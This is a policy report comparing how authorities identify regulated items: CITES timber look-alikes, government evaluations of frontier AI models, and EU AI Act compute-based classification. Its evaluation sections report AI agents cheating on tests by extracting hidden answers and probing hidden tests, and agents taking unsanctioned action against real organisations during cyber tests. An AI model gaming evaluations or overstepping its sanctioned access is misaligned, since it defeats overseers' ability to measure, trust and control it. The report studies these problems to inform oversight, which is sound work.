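Exporters object that their trade is controlled because other countries are weak at identifying species. At the 2025 conference, Gabon and other central African states asked to remove their African padauk, a red timber tree, from Appendix II. They cited healthy populations, sustainable management and better identification technology. The European Union, Kenya and the United Kingdom replied that padauk still met the look-alike criterion and that many officers couldn't get the technology. They also feared that listing only some countries' padauk would be hard to enforce. The request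 failed by 51 votes to 57. A similar request for red doussié, another African timber, failed by 49 to 56.

The padauk dispute shows why it matters which officers must be able to identify a species. If a species can leave the list only when officers everywhere can identify it, an exporting country could manage its forests perfectly and still need permits because officers at a port on another continent cannot. But if only the best-equipped officers need to identify it, smugglers can send their goods through less well-equipped ports. The criterion does not settle which standard applies, so members decide case by case.

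Conservationists reply that an Appendix II listing doesn't ban trade, and that a narrow list is easy to evade. In Hakai Magazine's *Voting on the Future of the Shark Fin Trade*, Luke Warwick of the Wildlife Conservation Society defends the look-alike rule as a way to streamline enforcement. A rosewood look-alike that is common today may also be the next tree that buyers exhaust. When the most valuable *hongmu* trees in China and India ran out, buyers turned to *D. cochinchinensis*, and when that became scarce, to *D. oliveri* and others. This history is a good reason to control substitutes in the same luxury market, but a weak reason to control a shrub that nobody trades or a plantation tree such as *D. sissoo*, which farmers grow widely in South Asia.

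Conservationists disagree about whether the look-alike criterion needs review. The United Kingdom asked the 2025 CITES conference for a study of how members apply it. FACE's *CoP20 Voting Guide* (2025), from a European hunting federation, backed the British document, and PerishableNews reported that a coalition of fishing associations wanted clearer guidance. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Center briefing CITES CoP20* opposed the document. Opponents argued that even a study paid for from outside would take up the secretariat's time. An amended version received 79 votes to 40, one vote short of the required two-thirds of votes cast. TRAFFIC, which monitors the wildlife trade, regretted that the conference had put off a deeper review of look-alike species and worried about unnecessary listings driven by enforcement problems.

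Changes to the appendices need the same two-thirds majority, which makes look-alike listings hard to pass and hard to undo. In 2025 a proposal to list every freshwater eel of the genus *Anguilla* lost by 35 votes to 100, although the EU argued that officers can't tell the species apart, especially as young eels. Opponents cited rapid identification technology, among other reasons. Bolivia's proposal to list the rose hair tarantula and 14 look-alikes won 72 to 54 in committee, short of two-thirds. The members later listed the rose hair tarantula alone, so officers now have to tell it from 14 similar spiders that need no permit.

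Better identification could eventually make some broad listings unnecessary. UNODC was leading work on timber identification tools before the 2016 conference, according to Forest Legality Initiative's *Key timber issues* (2021). In 2025, CITES members agreed to prioritize identification materials for important listed trees and their look-alikes. CITES has relied on external funds to maintain and expand its collection of timber identification resources. But a new tool would not answer the objection that kept padauk on the list unless it reached the ports that lack one.

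## Frontier AI: which governments can evaluate the most advanced models

Governments that want to control dangerous AI models worry mostly about frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and about particular abilities, such as breaking into a company's network without human help. To find out whether a model has such an ability, they need an AI evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do. A laboratory can identify a plank by comparing it with wood from a known tree, but governments have no such reference for AI models. The way the evaluator runs the test can affect the result enough to put the same model above or below a legal threshold.

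### What an evaluator needs

The public version of a model usually refuses dangerous requests, so testing it measures the developer's safeguards as much as the model's abilities. Governments therefore ask for versions with the safeguards off, and for access before public release. In May 2026, three companies signed agreements with the US government's testing centre that allow both, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

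Computing power matters because a model often does better when it can work for longer. Evaluators measure this work in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by the US company Anthropic, with a limit of 100 million tokens. AISI reported that the model was still improving when it reached the limit. A government with only enough computing power for a tenth as many tokens might have wrongly concluded that the model lacked certain abilities.

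At least part of the test has to stay secret. If the questions and answers leak onto the internet, developers may unintentionally train on them, and the next model will score well because it has memorized the answers. Writing good questions also takes subject experts. The US centre turned to a private company, Scale, for DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risk that models pose in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem as the first test from their partnership.

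Evaluators need specific skills to get a model's full performance. A model runs inside a harness, which is the software, tools and settings that pass it tasks and carry out its actions. A poor harness can make a strong model look weak, much as poor sample preparation can keep a good instrument from detecting a chemical.

Evaluators also need secure facilities. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and later described changes to the security of its tests. A government building its first evaluation team will face the same danger with less experience.

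### Why AI has no reference standard

The OPCW and UNODC can score laboratories because they know what is in the samples they send out. AI evaluators cannot be scored this way because no one can prepare a model with a known level of hacking ability, and even the developer has to test its model to find out what it can do.

A low score is especially hard to interpret, because the model may be weak or the evaluator may have given it too few tokens or the wrong tools. In one AISI test, Mythos Preview failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial control systems. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show weakness in that field, because the model had got stuck earlier, in the office network.

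Scores from different evaluators are also hard to compare. Irregular, a private evaluation company, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of its easy hacking challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). The model solved AISI's hardest simulated network in every run it completed. A ministry that had read only Irregular's result might think the model less capable than a ministry that had read only AISI's would, even though neither evaluator made a mistake.

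### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran into a different problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model with a ten-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR estimates the horizon from the pattern of successes and failures.

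GPT-5.6 Sol often succeeded by breaking the rules. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR (2026) detected more of this cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. The time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

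| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model and the same set of tasks. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so the second interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

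A law covering every model with a time horizon above 40 hours would exclude GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual rule but include it under either of the other two. The usual rule makes sense for measuring honest work, because a model that finds the answer to a two-day task by cheating hasn't shown that it can do two days of work. But a legislator who fears hacking might see the cheating as evidence of danger, since the model found and exploited weaknesses in the software around it. The drafter would have to specify whether the law covers models for their honest work or for this kind of danger, and one who had never run an evaluation might not know that the choice had to be made.

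METR still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It based this partly on other scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI progress. This is a reasonable expert judgement, but it would be harder to defend in court than a spectrum that matches a reference standard.

The problem goes beyond one model. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its own cyber capability evaluations.

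### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs AI tests, published two very different scores for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its ARC-AGI-3 test puts a model in unfamiliar puzzle games without explaining the rules or the goal. The results show how much a harness can affect a model's score, although the games do not involve weapons or hacking.

In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and shortens long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

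| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. Astra scored higher in the second harness with reasoning turned off than in the first at maximum effort. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

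ARC Prize reports both scores because the Standard harness compares models from different companies on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with features its own developer designed. A law about dangerous abilities should probably use the higher score, because an attacker will use whatever harness works best. But a government that wants to treat companies equally has good reason to test all their models the same way.

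If a law set its threshold at 80%, Astra would score below it with the Standard harness and above it with the Provider Adapter. The two states from the first section's invented example could therefore disagree about whether the law covers Astra. State A's engineers know how to set up the developer's own features, so they would find that it does. State B, using a simpler harness, would find that it doesn't and would have no way of noticing the error.

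Legislators could write the harness, the token budget and the scoring rule into the law. Every state would then run the same test, and a developer could check the result. But a fixed protocol quickly becomes outdated, as the UK's definition of nitazenes did, and a test that understates today's models by 37 points could be further off next year.

Evaluators also depend on developers for technical advice. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its harness, and in July 2026 complained that ARC Prize's official harness had made GPT-5.6 Sol look weak. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained how to get a better result. OpenAI wanted a high score because the test measures general ability and doing well is good publicity. If a high score triggered legal duties, a developer would have much less reason to point out that an evaluator was getting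 poor results.

### The UK's cyber evaluations

AISI's work on hacking shows what a well-funded government body can do. It builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. AISI noted in July 2026 that its earlier ranges contained a planted series of weaknesses and had no active defenders or defensive tools. Its newest range, Zero Energy, imitates a well-protected company that does sensitive commercial research, and has no planted route in. AISI spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

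AISI published the results on 1 December 2026:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | all that it completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the models' safeguards were off during the tests, so the public versions may behave differently. The network had automatic protection but no security staff to respond to an attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI thinks a better harness, a bigger budget or human guidance could have improved the results.

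At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs would have cost about $2,000, which almost any government could pay. Few could have produced the other things AISI had: a version of the model without safeguards, five months of specialist work, help from the American security company SpecterOps, and a review of the network's design by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Computing power was probably the easiest part to get in this case, so buying it may not be the best first step for a poorer government.

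Tests like this also become outdated. A reference standard for a drug is useful for as long as the drug is on the market, but Zero Energy can no longer distinguish the two best models except by speed and cost. AISI will have to build a harder test, and another government that received a copy of Zero Energy today would get a test that the strongest models already pass.

AISI's test gave the UK government a basis for security advice as well as a score. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at the National Cyber Security Centre, said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably defeat any well-protected organisation. Other governments can read this advice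 for free, but they had no say in what AISI tested or when it published.

### The American centre and the secret threshold

The US counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

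CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In November 2026 it had no permanent head. It had also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there. Critics fear political interference, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to give the centre a basis in law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

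The US government can do more than CAISI's small budget suggests, because other agencies test models in secret. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a category called "covered frontier models" for models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies develop a classified test and set the threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models cross it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had finalised the related voluntary testing framework by early August.

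The NSA director decides whether a model meets a definition that the public can't read. By contrast, anyone can look up the Convention's chemical families or the UK's definition of nitazenes. Secrecy has some advantages, because developers can't tune a model to pass a test they have never seen, and a detailed hacking test could help criminals. But it also means that no other government can apply the threshold or check whether the NSA applied it correctly.

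The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and judges models against it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't take money from the developers they would assess, should check the evaluation standards. This would bring in outside expertise without making the test public, but the check would still be American.

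### How the government bodies compare

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government bodies that evaluate AI. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). India and China are not members. A dash in the table means that information is missing, not that the body has no staff, money or access.

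| Body | Technical staff | Yearly budget | Legal basis for access | Pre-deployment access | Published evaluations or related work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | over 100 (June 2026) | £66 million (June 2026) | voluntary agreements (2025–26) | yes (June 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra, cyber (Dec 2026) |
| US CAISSI | – | $10 million (Nov 2026) | voluntary agreements (Nov 2026) | yes, with five companies (May 2026) | GLM-5.2 (mid-2026) |
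| EU AI Office | – | – | powers under the EU's AI Act | – | – |
| Canada | – | – | – | – | guidance on what evaluators should disclose (July 2026) |
| France | – | – | – | – | guidance on testing with few resources (July 2026) |
| Singapore | – | – | – | – | guidance on testing whole AI systems (July 2026) |
| Australia | – | – | – | – | research agreement with AISI (May 2026) |
| South Korea | – | – | – | – | network meeting in Seoul (July 2026) |
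| Japan | – | – | – | – | – |
| Kenya | – | – | – | – | – |
| India | – | – | – | – | – |
| China | – | – | – | – | – |

AISI describes itself in a job advertisement as the world's largest and best-funded team of its kind (*Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*). It also says it has priority access to a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. Its lead is likely to grow, because the UK government announced another £120 million for it in October 2026 (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Even spread over ten years, this would be £12 million a year, more than CAISSI's whole budget.

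Governments need access to the most advanced models, as well as money, to evaluate them. CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, all American companies with reasons to stay on good terms with their own government. A country with ten times CAISI's budget but no major AI company of its own might find it harder to get the same access.

### Dependence on developers and private evaluators

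The two best-documented bodies, CAISI and AISI, test unreleased models because developers let them. CAISI's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from 2024, and the government later renegotiated them to fit the new administration's policy, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). AISI has described its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary. The NSA's programme is also voluntary. In August the agency's deputy director said it wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

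A company that voluntarily gives a government access to its models can also withdraw that access or attach conditions, whereas an importer can't refuse a customs inspection just because the last test went badly.

The American AI Security Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review by another 30. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model, so the NSA would need enough evaluators to keep up with releases.

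Private evaluators have some of the same problems as governments. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and METR didn't change any conclusions as a result of their review. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and it asked readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American bill, argues that outside testers also lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

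Governments use private evaluators. AISI worked with Irregular on how much computing power a cyber evaluation needs, and with SpecterOps on Zero Energy. This is sensible because experts are scarce and many work for companies. It can become a problem if an evaluator gets most of its income from AI developers, since it could lose a customer by giving a harsh evaluation.

Government bodies can have financial ties to developers as well. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the UK's planned AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which the British government also tests. The lab is separate from AISI, and there is no evidence that the credits have influenced any evaluation.

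### What other governments can do

Most governments have no agreement with a developer and no evaluation team. They can read what AISI, METR and the developers publish, but those publications cover only the risks that these organisations chose to study. AISI says it informs policymakers in allied governments, so some countries learn more than the public does. Australia's institute has an agreement with AISI to share research findings, and Germany signed a joint statement with the UK in June 2026 on making advanced AI safe. Countries with weaker ties to the UK presumably wait for publication.

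Governments can also test open-weight models, and they don't need the developer's permission because anyone can download and run these models. CAISSI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and joined AISI in testing the cyber abilities of another, Kimi K3. A smaller country could run similar tests with rented computers and a few engineers, although its results would depend on the quality of its harness.

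Open-weight models usually arrive later than closed models of similar ability. In 2026 AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A government that tests only open-weight models may therefore learn about a dangerous ability half a year after it first appeared. By then anyone can download a model that has it, and no one can recall the copies.

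Free tools make it cheaper to start evaluating models. AISI publishes Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and parts of its other research systems. The network's members run joint exercises and completed their first guide to good practice in July 2026. The guide covers how to choose a test, how to make results comparable and how to bring out a model's full ability, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

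France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security recommends that teams with few resources first establish what decision a test will inform and which result would change it, then start with a cheap test and go deeper only if they find something. For instance, a country that will never block a model's release has little use for a precise estimate of a model's time horizon. It might learn more by testing whether models can attack the software its hospitals use.

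### One good laboratory or many dependent states?

Leaving evaluation to a few governments has advantages. Copies of the same AI model are identical, so one careful evaluation can inform every government, whereas each drum of chemicals may contain something different, so every port needs access to a test. Having 100 countries each spend five months building a network like Zero Energy would waste the time of scarce experts. Secret tests are also more likely to leak if many organisations hold copies, and developers would be reluctant to send versions of their models without safeguards to every government that asked.

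This argument is strongest for the model itself. Companies run the same model with different tools, instructions and safeguards, which can change what it does, as the two ARC-AGI-3 scores show. A determination made in London may not apply to a product sold in Nairobi, even if the product uses the same model.

Relying on a few bodies also means depending on their governments' priorities. CAISI's tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A country that wanted to regulate an American model would therefore be seeking evidence from a body whose job includes opposing such rules where it considers them unnecessary. CAISI has also published nothing new since the summer, so even a country willing to rely on it may have no recent findings to use. AISI is more open, but a future British government could cut its budget or keep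 its results secret, and developers could stop giving it access.

Errors are another reason not to rely on one evaluator. AISI found the mistake in Zero Energy's configuration and published it. If only one body tested a model and missed such a mistake, every government that relied on the result would make the same wrong decision. Two or three independent evaluators would make this less likely and would cost far less than a laboratory in every country.

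On balance, the case for concentrating evaluation capacity is strong for building tests but weaker for interpreting the results. A government that doesn't run its own evaluations still needs a few people who can ask which version of the model the evaluator tested, which harness and how many tokens it used, and how it scored cheating. Even specialists get this wrong. After Astra's release, many reports compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the outlet's own reporters had made the same comparison without a warning.

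## The European Union's single authority for classifying AI models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, classifies the most powerful AI models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It alone decides whether a model belongs to the Act's strictest class, and its decision applies in all 27 member states. Germany and Malta may reach different findings about the same drum of solvent because each relies on its own laboratory, but neither has to evaluate an AI model because the Commission's AI Office does it for both.

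The Act calls the class "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and other companies can build products on it. Systemic risks are specific to the most advanced of these models and could significantly affect the EU market. Providers, the companies that develop the models and put them on the market, must test any model in the class for weaknesses, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) adds that releasing a model under an open licence does not exempt its provider from these duties.

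### How a model enters the class

The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter the class. A model belongs if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as additions and multiplications. The Commission can also designate a model that it considers equivalent in capabilities or impact.

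The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets, or will meet, the capability condition. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that the Act's drafters expected providers to know this before training ends, because training on this scale takes so much planning. If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model once it finds out.

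The provider may argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines require such arguments to rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Pointing to a small number of customers would presumably not be enough. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

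The Commission designates models using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters (the numbers set during training), the size or quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles, according to Prighter's *Annex XIII*. The Commission can also consider training compute, or infer it from the training's estimated cost, duration or energy use. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only for new reasons.

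*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed several other parts of the Act but did not change the definition of the class, the notification procedure, Annex XIII or the Commission's power to evaluate models. The Commission can still change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects, normally within three months.

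### A borderline model

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training compute is:

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model processes in training. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software corrects it. This model comes to 9.0 × 10²⁴ operations, 10% below the threshold. Small errors in the company's figures would change the result:

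| | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated compute | Presumed in the class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's figures | 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | no |
| 12% more parameters | 112 billion | 15 trillion | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | yes |
| 12% more tokens | 100 billion | 16.8 trillion | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | yes |
| 6% more of both | 106 billion | 15.9 trillion | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | yes |

Outsiders could easily make much larger errors. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. Training a model that has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations for 15 trillion tokens. An analyst who knew only the total size would estimate ten times as much and wrongly place the model in the class. Analysts can also underestimate compute when a company trains twice on the same data. Two passes over 7.5 trillion tokens count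 as 15 trillion, so someone who knew only the size of the data set would estimate half the true compute.

The Act counts cumulative compute, including later stages of training. If the company in the table then used another 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations to improve its model through trial and error, the total would rise to 1.02 × 10²⁵ and the company would have to notify the Commission.

The Commission could check the estimate against the company's hardware. If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run at 40% of that speed for 26 days, they perform about 9.0 × 10²⁴ operations. At 45% they would cross the threshold, so the check depends on accurate company records of how heavily it used the chips.

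This determination needs no instrument or reference standard, and an official in any member state could do the arithmetic. But the right numbers are hard to obtain, because for many models only the provider knows them.

### How the Commission can check

The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", informal exchanges in which it raises questions with a provider, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If these don't settle the matter, the Office can use formal powers. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Office demand documents and other information by a deadline and fine a provider for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

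The AI Office can also evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access the Commission can demand. This includes the model's source code, its weights (the parameter values that training produced) and the computers that run it, up to the level of access the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the provider to learn the test questions and prepare the next model for them. The British and American institutes, by contrast, rely on voluntary agreements.

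The Act isn't entirely clear about when the office may evaluate a model to decide whether it belongs to the class. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation to check whether a provider is meeting its obligations, or to investigate risks from a model already in the class. Notifying the Commission is an obligation, so a suspected failure to notify would probably be enough to justify an evaluation.

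An alert from the Act's scientific panel gives the Commission a clearer basis for investigating a model. The panel's 60 independent experts advise on classification and evaluation methods, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. They can formally alert the AI Office if they suspect that a model meets the conditions for the class, and the Commission may then use its powers to investigate, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider. Companies that build products on someone else's model can file complaints, and whistleblowers, who may know the real token count, have a separate reporting tool.

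The Commission can appoint outside experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to evaluate a model. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but few people can do such work, and some who can, such as METR and Irregular, have tested OpenAI's models. The Commission may exclude some of the best evaluators if it applies the rule strictly, but if it applies the rule loosely, a provider facing a fine or its competitors will have a reason to attack the result.

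### Staff, contracts and the first requests

The AI Office had 140 staff before its enforcement powers began, and 40 of them worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The UK's institute has over 100 technical staff. The EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the Commission, and Anthropic has offered that agency access to its Mythos model.

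The AI Office buys some of the expertise it lacks. The European Commission says the office has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, with a separate contract for evaluating AI agents. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on providers' statements alone. The July amendments require "adequate resources" for the office but leave the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

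The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Later that month it sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Over the summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

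Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives a figure of more than 30 for the copyright group alone. The safety questions covered independent evaluations, protection against attack and monitoring after release. Virkkunen said the models were becoming harder to evaluate, so the Commission had sent the companies guidance on how an external evaluation should work.

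In October she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). A provider with inadequate safeguards risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies and had not announced any breach or fine.

These requests are little evidence of how well the Commission can classify models. They concern how providers manage models and disclose training data, and the Commission has not described any of them as a dispute over whether a model belongs to the class. The largest providers may have little interest in disputing classification. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which has a chapter on safety for models in the class. A case involving a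 smaller company with a model near the threshold would test the system better.

### What stays with national authorities

National authorities supervise most products that companies build with AI. Suppose a Portuguese firm uses an OpenAI model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The Commission decides whether the model belongs to the systemic-risk class, but a Portuguese authority supervises the tool. If OpenAI had built the tool, the AI Office would be responsible for both. This arrangement has exceptions, including AI in products such as medical devices and AI that courts use.

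National authorities have been slow to get started. The European Commission wrote to governments telling them to name their authorities, and to report their money and staff, by 2 August 2025. Almost a year later, the July amendments cited delays in setting up these authorities and late technical standards among the reasons for postponing the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as the applicant-ranking tool. The rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments also refer to a risk of uneven application across member states. The governments' reports on money and staff would be better evidence of how unequal the authorities are, but the Commission has not published a comparison.

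A weaker authority can pay experts from the scientific panel for advice, at the same rate the Commission pays. If it suspects a breach in an AI system that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the office to investigate, and the office must reply within four months. As with reachback in customs, the authority must first notice a problem, and here it must also give well-founded reasons for its suspicion.

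### Is compute a good measure of risk?

Critics object that training compute is a poor proxy for what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, and Pinsent Masons pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek as a reason to reconsider the threshold. The threshold also doesn't account for gains that come after training, such as those from a better harness. A developer can also avoid the class by stopping training just below the threshold, for example at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

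The threshold can also cover too many models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained that 10²⁵ was an initial figure meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing. As computing power becomes cheaper, more companies will exceed the threshold with models that are no longer near the frontier.

Defenders of the compute threshold can reply that it is useful as a first filter because a provider can calculate compute before the model is finished. A capability test needs a working model, and its result depends on the harness. Under the Act, crossing the threshold creates only a presumption, which providers of harmless models can rebut, and the Commission can designate dangerous models below the threshold. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues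 (2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, examines another possible criterion, how widely people use a model.

This is a good defence of having a threshold, but the corrections work better for false positives than for false negatives. A provider has good reason to tell the Commission that a model above the threshold is harmless, but no reason to report a dangerous model below it, so the Commission or its panel has to notice that model. The AI Office therefore needs the same skill in evaluating models that a simple compute rule was supposed to make less necessary. Lowering the threshold would catch more dangerous models but would also give the office more notifications and rebuttals to assess.

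### Can the Commission trust the providers' figures?

The other common objection is that the Commission relies on the companies it regulates to report their own compute. In the example above, an understatement of just over 10% was enough to keep a model out of the class.

The Commission can verify some of this. If it obtains the weights, it can count the parameters exactly, but it needs training records or the chip data to determine how many tokens the model processed in training. False answers can lead to fines, and an employee who knows the real figure could report it. These measures should deter a large company from lying, because many of its staff would know and a fine of 3% of its turnover would be large. They are less useful against a company that kept poor records or made an honest mistake, as it may not have the right answer either.

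Relying on providers for data also does less harm here than it would if each member state had to obtain the data itself. Malta alone would be very unlikely to get OpenAI's weights, but the Commission can demand them on behalf of the whole EU market. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

### Could other countries copy the design?

Any country could write a compute threshold into its law, but getting providers to comply would be harder. A company is unlikely to hand over its weights to a small country if it can stop selling there instead, and it might not even notify the government. A group of countries could bargain together, but they would need a way to make one body's decision binding on all of them.

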